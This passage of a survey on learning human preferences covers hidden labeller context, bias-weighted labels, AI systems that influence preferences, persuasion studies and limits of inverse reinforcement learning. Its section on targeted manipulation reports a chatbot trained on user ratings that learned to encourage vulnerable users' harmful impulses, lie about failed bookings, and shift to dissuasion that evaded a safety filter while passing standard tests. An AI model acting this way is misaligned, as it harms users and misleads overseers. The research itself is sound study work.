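They tested both on HH-RLHF, a data set in which labellers judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model doesn't receive the criterion, so it is hidden context. For the normal version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in value with the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone and 53% with both. The method had thus detected the conflict between the two criteria from the comparisons alone.

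They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. The distributional models did slightly worse when they compared mean values, at 31% and 32%. When they instead scored each response by a value near the bottom of its range (the lowest 1%), the rates fell to 20% and 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A harmful answer may be very good by one criterion and very bad by the other, and the low value reflects the bad rating. These tests covered reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

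The method shows where labels conflict, but not who disagrees or why. It also treats the values of two responses as independent, even though in the example above the people who value B highly are exactly those who place no value on A. Because it learns from the same comparisons, it can't infer that B is worth 10 to them.

Knowing z would be more useful than knowing its spread. A system that gave A to the majority and B to the minority would achieve an average value of 4.6, more than either response alone. Some data sets therefore record labellers' age, gender or nationality. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link labellers' backgrounds to how they label toxic language, sentiment and political stance. It also cites a finding from the Community Alignment data set that people's preferences vary far more than models' responses do. If both responses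 in a comparison suit the same kind of person, a labeller who wants something else cannot show it.

Arzberger and colleagues object that fixed demographic facts don't show which part of a person's background mattered for a given judgement. They asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, say which aspects of their identity or experience felt relevant, highlight the words that had influenced them, and explain the connection between the two. The relevant aspects depended on the text. Workers drew on other people's perspectives as well as their own, and were often openly unsure. Some found it emotionally demanding to disclose so much.

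This information is richer than a column for nationality, but it takes much longer to collect. The task took 32 minutes on average, whereas evaluators in the 2017 robot experiments spent a few seconds on each comparison. Reflection also led some workers to reconsider their views. Without a group that labelled the same texts in the ordinary way, one can't tell how much reflection changed the labels, or whether a developer should use the more considered judgement.

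### Judgements that change along the way

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model a person whose internal state changes during an interaction. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may be amused by one paragraph and frustrated by the next, or may gradually lose confidence that the text is getting anywhere. At each step t the person enters a state z_t, with odds that depend on everything so far, including their earlier states. The reward is then

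r(s_t, a_t, z_t),

and the person's feedback depends on this reward, with some noise. The algorithm sees the situations, the actions and the feedback, but never z_t. A joke can therefore earn a high reward after a clear explanation and a low one after three failed attempts, which a reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't represent.

Since z_t is hidden, Kausik and colleagues replace it with its probabilities given the visible history, and prove that this leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. An algorithm therefore needs to learn only how a conversation affects people on average. This accounts for frustration that the conversation caused, but the model can only treat a bad mood the labeller arrived with as random variation.

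Treating every possible history as a separate situation would be impractical, because the number of histories grows exponentially with length. The paper's algorithms instead use regularities in how the internal state develops. Feedback partway through can also help a great deal, which Kausik and colleagues compare to opening a combination lock by listening for clicks. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if every correct digit clicks reliably, 40 tries are enough. Asking a reader for a reaction after each paragraph could help in the same way. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test whether real readers' states are regular enough for the algorithms to work.

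Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, estimate which labels a cognitive bias has distorted and give those labels less weight, rather than modelling the labeller's state. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

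An AI judge estimates the probability D that the labeller's choice reflects such a bias. The rationality parameter for that label is

β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, D = 0.2 gives β = 0.95 and D = 0.8 gives β = 0.05. When two responses have equal rewards, a label's influence on the next update is proportional to β. Three labels that the judge considers biased then have a combined weight of about 0.15, against 0.95 for one that it considers sound, so a correct minority can outweigh a biased majority.

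No positive β can represent a person who is reliably wrong (see the first section). Horter and colleagues address this by using a judge to identify the wrong answers. The result is not strictly a model of choice, because its probabilities can add up to more than 100%. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 2, the formula gives an 87% probability of choosing it and a 48% probability of choosing the biased answer. The method is better understood as a way of weighting labels.

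The experiments used simulated labels. The researchers turned questions from two data sets into pairs, each with a correct answer and a typical biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model then chose the correct answer:

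| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Biased labels, β = 1 throughout | 2% | about 10% |
| Biased labels, β set by the judge | 68% | 49% |

Lower fixed values of β didn't help, because they reduce the weight of good and bad labels alike. On the BRU test, which had only 21 questions, the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant. With five biased labels for each correct one, the method still reached 54% on CogBias.

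The method's success depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1. For the four where it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by 1 point at most. On CogBias, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong. So the method needs some source of correct answers, though far fewer than the number of labels.

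Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in using an AI model to judge that people didn't mean what they chose. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-established psychological experiments show that people reason less well. This is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a right answer, but less so for loss aversion. They list loss aversion among the distortions of human judgement, while KTO builds it into the value that training maximizes. A loss-averse person may be making a mistake or may simply care more about losses, and we can't tell which from how people usually behave.

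### When the AI system changes the person

In Kausik and colleagues' model, the policy's actions affect the internal state, which affects the reward. The best policy may therefore be one that puts people in a state where they are easily satisfied. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what an AI system should aim for when it can influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. In their model, the person's state z_t changes over time, partly in response to the AI, and each state has its own reward function. An action's value can then depend on which version of the person evaluates it.

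In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further conspiracy content at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to him at the start, then showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

counting each step by the rating Bob would give at that moment. This is positive from three steps onwards, so a system that maximizes his satisfaction over time will convert him.

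Letting the original Bob decide would prevent this. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his reward, the same rule would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Acting on a person's early preferences can also make them unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him averse to it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

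The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Evaluation that counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so any influence that ends in approval succeeds |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown, or make them miserable later |
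| The one they would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, using only policies that leave their development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | Limits what the system can do, and still rewards clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen in advance | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
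| Every version they could become, none of which may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

Recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the first row. Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF for chatbots near the second row, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Correcting for cognitive biases belongs in the seventh row, so the charge of paternalism against Horter and colleagues is one case of a more general difficulty.

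Having a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It rules out slow manipulation, and it may leave too little time for influence to increase reward, as in Bob's case. But clickbait increases reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system has to look further ahead to learn to avoid it.

The mathematics doesn't determine the right row either. If the conspiracy theories were algebra lessons, and Bob were a pupil who disliked them at first and later loved them, the numbers could stay the same, but most people would approve of the influence. The cases differ in whether the change is legitimate, which the reward functions don't represent. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

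### Learning which users to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on user ratings would produce harmful influence. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, with repeated rounds of KTO. In each round the model talked to simulated users, whose thumbs up or down became the data for the next round.

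In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage them. In another, users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their worst impulses, so the researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with background suggesting, for example, that the user was gullible and depended on the chatbot. The results held when the background didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

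This same ability raised the average value to 4.6 in the earlier example. A system that recognizes what kind of person it is talking to can give each person what they need or whatever earns a good rating, and training on ratings doesn't distinguish between the two. Labellers who judge other people's conversations are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about them.

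Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible and a developer checks 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none of them involve a susceptible user. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but made the model look better on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

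The users in all these experiments were language models instructed on what to reward. The researchers didn't test real users because of cost and ethical problems. The study therefore shows what training does with such feedback, not how many real people give it. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### How much a conversation changes people

Persuasion experiments have measured how much AI systems influence real people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate their agreement again. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate some of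 a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A false belief acquired this way would affect any feedback the person gave.

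Covert persuasion had a much smaller effect in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

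The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, while the open one could argue throughout, which probably explains the difference better than openness itself. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations, which fits the explanation that the chance to argue matters. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because chatbots can't force users into a debate. Tadepalli had already argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects in studies were not showing up in the real world.

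These results make it less likely that chatbots are quietly changing most users' politics. They are weaker evidence about the behaviour Williams and colleagues found. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points. The covert chatbot also followed a fixed instruction on one topic, whereas a model trained on ratings can learn which users to influence and how. Nobody has yet tested this with real people.

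Feedback also depends on when it is collected. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation therefore capture people when the AI's influence is strongest. If a developer asked the same people again months later, their opinions would be closer to those they held before the conversation, though other things would also have changed them by then.

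## Whether beliefs and goals can be recovered from behaviour

The remedies in the last few sections all start from some knowledge of the person, such as what they believe about a silent log, how far ahead they plan or which biases affect them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can't learn both these things and the person's goal from behaviour alone. Even if it knew what the person would do in every possible situation, it could not work out what they want without an assumption about how they choose.

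### One behaviour, three explanations

In this argument, a person is a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is the planner from the first section, the function that takes in a reward and returns a policy. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The planner includes everything that affects how what the person wants turns into what they do, including false beliefs, limited foresight and lapses of attention. An algorithm that knows π has to find the pair that produced it.

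Suppose Ana drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for morning coffee and evening tea, 0 otherwise | Picks the drink with the highest reward | Make coffee in the morning and tea in the evening |
| Anti-rational | −1 for morning coffee and evening tea, 0 otherwise | Picks the drink with the lowest reward | Make tea in the morning and coffee in the evening |
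| Habit | 0 for everything | Picks the same drinks whatever the reward | Nothing, since no drink matters to her |

All three predict Ana's behaviour perfectly, so watching her for another year wouldn't separate them.

In general, every reward is compatible with everything the person does. To prove this for any behaviour π and any reward R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π. The assistant also has no safe policy, because whichever one it adopts, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Showing labellers more can reduce the ambiguity left by partial observation, but no amount of observation reduces this ambiguity about the person's reward.

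### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and the theory that Ana is anti-rational looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Suppose the shortest program for Ana's entire behaviour takes 1,000 bits. The habit explanation needs that program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, perhaps 20 bits. Applying any pair's planner to its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, and the habit explanation is close to that minimum. The pair that people would consider correct also has to specify which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. If that brings its length to 1,300 bits, and each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability,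 the correct pair starts out less probable than the habit explanation by a factor of 2²⁸⁰. The anti-rational explanation is also simple, because it takes only a few bits to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the minimum. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The degenerate explanations are provably simple in any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. One could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-symbol name, but the designer would already have to know which pair is correct. The claim that the correct pair is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality depend on many incidental factors. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and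 people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

The conjecture may be false, and the true planner and reward might be the most compact description of what Ana does. Even then, the program for her habit could compute the true planner's choice internally and output the result as a habit, so the correct explanation would be at best as simple as the degenerate one.

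### Assumptions that break the tie

People understand each other's wishes well enough to live together, so something must let them choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't teach these assumptions. The impossibility result depends on allowing p, which maps rewards to behaviour, to be any function, and fairly modest assumptions restrict p.

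Suppose Ana is offered $5 or $10 and takes the $10. If we assume that she prefers more money and that she chooses drinks the same way she chooses sums of money, her choice rules out the anti-rational planner, which would have taken the $5. If she still takes the larger sum when the two swap places, that rules out a fixed habit too. Reddy and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they estimated people's false beliefs from tasks with known goals, and inverse planning starts from the assumption that people plan sensibly.

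These assumptions can fail. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Only the other two tens would beat her, and before any betting the chance that Bob holds them is 1 in 990. But Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet.

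If Alice wants money, she called Bob's bet in their poker game because she trusted the odds and expected to win. But if she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing a large sum, she called because his confidence convinced her that he held the tens he needed to win. These explanations give her opposite rewards, but her beliefs also differ in a way that leads to the same action. An observer who assumes that poker players want to win would choose the first explanation, which would be wrong if Alice wants to lose. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, though the observer would still need assumptions to interpret what she did.

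Examining how Alice reaches her decision could also help. If she were a program, one version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half. Both would take the same action, but their code would reveal different purposes, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Doing the same for a human Alice would require identifying the corresponding quantities in her brain.

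### Which errors each human model tolerates

Recovering goals from behaviour therefore requires some model of the human, and that model will contain errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. How much the errors matter depends on what the learned reward is for. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two standards for judging the learned reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

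They apply these standards to the three usual models of a demonstrator, assuming unlimited data. The Boltzmann model here values an action by the reward it would lead to if the person acted perfectly afterwards. The maximum-entropy model accounts for noise in the person's later actions.

| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
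| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but no simple description exists | A wrong amount of noise |

Suppose three roads to work have values of 3, 2 and 1, and a driver takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time because the driver tends to forget the second. The Boltzmann model will wrongly rank the third road above the second but still identify the first as the best. Someone using the model to choose a road will therefore choose correctly while the first is open, but if it closes, they will take the third road instead of the better second one.

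None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor, which represents the person's patience, or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes. If the algorithm uses the true probabilities and the person acts on false ones, the model has the second error. So the standard models do not allow for false beliefs about how the world works, which are common, as earlier sections showed.

### How small errors can mislead

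*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the learned reward can be from the true one when a model is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are 0 apart if they rank all policies identically and 1 apart if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For all three models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the action probabilities can put the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

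For example, someone can go straight home in one step or make a detour in two, and an algorithm that assumes a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 infers that going straight home is worth 5 and the detour 0. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the second. At γ = 0.9, the detour's value changes by 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the altered reward explains the behaviour just as well, and the data give the algorithm no basis for choosing between the two rewards. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.89, the change is 900 − 890 = 10, and the altered reward makes the detour better than going straight home by 5.

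False beliefs about actions cause the same problem. Suppose a person on a grid wrongly thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward gives 1 point for each movement. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The person expects an average of 1 point from stepping right under either reward, so they behave the same way under both. On a dry floor, where a step to the right always goes straight, it earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 under the second.

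These are worst cases. The detour example needed rewards of around 1,000 to overturn a preference of 5. If the adjustments were limited to 10 points, the detour would gain only 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single counterexample breaks their guarantee, even if most rewards cause no trouble, and that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the problems. Real algorithms usually favour small or simple rewards, but relying on this requires a further assumption about the person, that their true reward is among the ones the algorithm favours.

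A third result concerns small changes in behaviour, which can come from limited observations or a wrong model. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.02 chooses tea 50.5% of the time if β = 1, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time, so a slight error in the observed share can reverse the inferred preference. This mistake does the person little harm, because they hardly care which they get. However, Skalse and Abate prove that excluding rewards close to zero doesn't remove the problem, since a reward can have large values and still barely distinguish one policy from another.

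Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, as the first section described. Under their smoothness condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c measures how sharply the person's behaviour responds to changes in the reward. If the error in the human model is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for c = 1 but 2 for c = 0.01. The condition excludes people who behave almost identically under very different rewards, which are the cases behind the negative results. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is usually false. They add that squared error can be small between rewards with opposite rankings, as in the tea example.

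Better models of humans lead to better rewards when different goals produce visibly different behaviour. Developers can sometimes arrange this by choosing tasks in which people with different goals would act differently.

### Options the person never considered

A human model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, plainer packet that contains more.

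Suppose a robot starts with even odds between two theories: the shopper wants more peanuts for the money, or the shopper likes flashy packaging. Under each theory, the shopper values the preferred packet 1 more than the other, and β = 2. The shopper buys the flashy packet. If the robot thinks the shopper compared both packets, this purchase has a probability of 12% under the first theory and 88% under the second, so the robot becomes 88% confident that the shopper likes the packaging. After five such trips, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. If the robot knew that the shopper had seen only one packet, the purchases would give it no evidence about packaging, and the odds would stay even.

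Freedman and colleagues compared mistakes of this kind by simulating people who demonstrated paths through grids containing a goal and patches of lava. When the person's options included the best path, a robot that assumed the person had fewer options than they did tended to become overconfident, and one that assumed they had more tended to become underconfident. These two errors mirror each other, so if both are equally likely and the person would give the same demonstration either way, their average effect on performance is exactly zero.

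The serious failures came when the best path was on the robot's list of options but not on the person's. In the worst of these cases, the person's list also contained paths that the robot's lacked, and the loss could be ten times larger than in the related cases. At the extreme, the best demonstration the person can think of is the worst on the robot's list, so the robot infers that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

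A small oversight about which options a person considered can lead a robot to misread what they want. In one grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot treated this as a deliberate rejection of the safe path. In the main experiment, the typical loss was zero for every kind of error, and the average depended on a few bad cases that a developer who tests a handful of tasks could easily miss.

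One version of the problem is easy to detect. If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot's model must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe policy.

### Known biases and learned ones

Biases needn't make people's goals harder to infer if the algorithm models them correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, seven of the eight, at some strengths, made a correctly modelled person's behaviour reveal more about their reward than a rational person's did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

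In one example, two rewards lie on either side of a dangerous hole. A rational person near the hole moves away from it whichever reward is larger. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the algorithm can infer which one they want. The effect also appeared in the driving simulation described earlier, which had four equally likely rewards. The algorithm typically gave the correct reward a probability of 25%, no better than a guess, after watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, and 50% after watching the one who planned three.

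Treating these people as just noisy harmed the inference far more than their irrationality did. Results differed much more between correct and incorrect models of the person than between one bias and another. Even a model with a slightly wrong type of bias helped. When the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, an algorithm that assumed they discounted the future heavily did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

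Chan and colleagues simulated people because they could not otherwise have checked the inferred rewards. With real participants, they would have had to infer the true rewards from behaviour or statements, using a model that might itself be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem in inferring rewards, and it also applies to evaluating the method. The simulations leave open how often real people's biases are informative.

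Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn a demonstrator's biases instead of specifying them, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Their algorithm represented the demonstrator's planner as a neural network and looked for a bias shared across many similar tasks. Using many tasks isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner with every reward reversed fits the behaviour equally well. The researchers therefore added one of two assumptions. Either the algorithm was given the rewards for some tasks, or its planner started close to noisily rational and then adapted to the demonstrator's behaviour.

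Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt, but the practical gains were small. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the learned planner, which was more brittle than exact planning, according to Chan and colleagues. Hong and colleagues cite the study's conclusion that learning general biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the brittleness may no longer be much of an obstacle, but a better network would still need one of the two assumptions.

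### The case for a simple human model

Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably keep the Boltzmann rule and leave out internal states. The rule is crude, but it identifies the best policies whenever people choose the best actions more often than the others, whatever the reason for their mistakes. A wrong value of β doesn't change the ranking of policies. The discount factor and the action probabilities still have to be right, but a richer model of how people plan would generally need those too.

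A model that allows for more kinds of human error can mistake a real preference for an error. For example, an algorithm that allows for temptation may see someone buy a doughnut on the way to a vegetarian café and infer that they wanted to go to the café but gave in to temptation. If they simply like doughnuts, a system trained on this inference will steer them away from something they enjoy, whereas one using the Boltzmann rule would at least have given them what they chose. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme case, in which an AI system that serves a person's reward perfectly but considers the person irrational can increase that reward by taking decisions away from them.

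Better data may also help more than a better model of human psychology. White lines fixed the robot hand problem without any theory of depth perception, and the agent's commands could be added to the installation log without a belief matrix. Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, inspecting learned rewards before using them, and training policies in ways that allow for errors in the reward.

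This case is strongest when errors are small or point in different directions. It fails when most people make the same mistake, because the most common action is then no longer the best one. Improving the data also can't help with flaws that labellers can't recognize. A sensible compromise would be to model a state when there is separate evidence about it, such as a record of what the labeller saw, and to treat the rest as noise. Modelling a doughnut purchase as temptation, for example, would then require evidence that the buyer regretted it.

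### Is there a settled reward to recover?

The impossibility argument assumes that the person has a true reward R, even if nobody can identify it. Research on how people form preferences casts doubt on this. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets with similar average payouts, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one.

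No single ranking of the bets fits both answers. A developer who collected comparisons would infer that these people prefer the safer bet, while one who asked them to value each bet separately would infer the reverse. A planner could reconcile the answers by treating one of the two questions as a source of bias, but the behaviour doesn't show which question is biasing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's work led to the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind, instead of recalling one they already had.

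Other experiments fit this view. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Slovic and Amos Tversky found that some participants who heard arguments for one choice between gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational. If the reward is whatever a person would want after reflection, it may depend on which arguments they hear first.

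Constructed preferences don't make every goal uncertain. The traveller in the earlier example wants to catch the flight however anyone phrases the question. Goals are less certain when people face unfamiliar choices or trade-offs they rarely make, and labellers make many judgements of this kind, such as how much accuracy to give up for a clearer explanation.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They think developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

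Standards for an AI system's role would replace part of the reward that an algorithm has to recover, but the system would still need to infer the user's immediate goal and relevant beliefs. A human travel agent, for example, can serve a client well without a complete account of what the client values, because the job limits what counts as good service. The agent still has to find out where the client wants to go and whether the client has misread the timetable.

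### What self-reports add

The obvious way to learn what someone wants, and why, is to ask them. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions for people should reason as those people would with enough time and information, and that developers should therefore collect people's reasons as well as their choices. They surveyed 150 people in the United States about 16 areas. In 5 of them, including medical allocation and bail decisions, most respondents preferred an AI that reasoned like a thoughtful person over equally accurate alternatives. The survey doesn't show whether people's reasoning can be recovered.

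Researchers who model people's moral choices often assume that people add up weighted considerations, such as a patient's age and expected benefit. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about their decisions, many described rules with thresholds instead. No set of weights can reproduce such a rule exactly, so the interviews revealed an error in the human model that more choices of the same kind might not have exposed.

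Developers can then test what people say. If someone claims to ignore age below 60, a researcher can vary the patient's age within that range and see whether the choice changes. Eye tracking, or a screen that hides each item until the person clicks on it, can show which information the person looked at. In the peanut example, this would have shown the robot whether the shopper saw the cheaper packet.

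The impossibility argument also applies to self-reports, because speaking is behaviour. An anti-rational planner could make Ana say that she likes coffee in the morning when she hates it. Using her answer requires assuming that people usually try to describe their wishes truthfully. That is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of how they choose, and people rely on it every day. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which self-reports were more accurate than many other ways of eliciting people's reasoning, but acknowledge that people make mistakes, mislead, and say what they think others want to hear.

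People's statements and choices can also conflict. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who claims to value educational diversity but consistently favours graduates of elite universities. The manager may value diversity but be biased, or may value elite degrees and not want to admit it. The researchers propose showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decisions.

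This is the only method in this section that gives the person a say in which explanation the system adopts. But the manager may never have decided how much diversity matters compared with a famous university. Keswani and colleagues note that participants in studies of repeated choices report needing time and experience to work out how they want to decide. A manager who is still working this out may decide only when the system asks, and the answer could depend on how the system presents the conflict.

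## Language models as simulations of the person

Language models learn from text in which people argue, complain, give advice and explain themselves. A developer who can't write down how a labeller thinks might therefore use a language model to simulate that thinking. Some of the methods described so far already use language models this way. The judge in AI feedback guesses what the user wants, and in hindsight simulation a language model simulates the customer. Whether the simulation is good enough depends on what the developer needs it for.

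### Predicting, explaining and helping

Suppose Nina leaves her passport in a desk drawer, and while she is out, her brother moves it to a suitcase. Where will she look when she comes back for it? The right answer is the drawer, and a model can reach it in at least two ways. It may have learned that people look where they left things, or it may represent that Nina wants the passport and believes it is in the drawer. These give different answers if Nina watched through the window as her brother moved the passport. The rule about habits still gives "the drawer", while a model that tracks her belief gives "the suitcase".

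Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others theory of mind. BigToM, a benchmark for it, contains pairs of stories like these. Under strict scoring, a pair counts only if both answers are right, so random guessing between two places would pass 25% of the time.

Neither answer helps Nina. If she asks an assistant to book a taxi to the airport, a helpful one also tells her about the suitcase. To do that, it has to notice that her belief is false, recognize that the error matters for her trip, and speak up even though she didn't ask. An assistant could answer every question about her beliefs correctly and still book the taxi without mentioning the suitcase.

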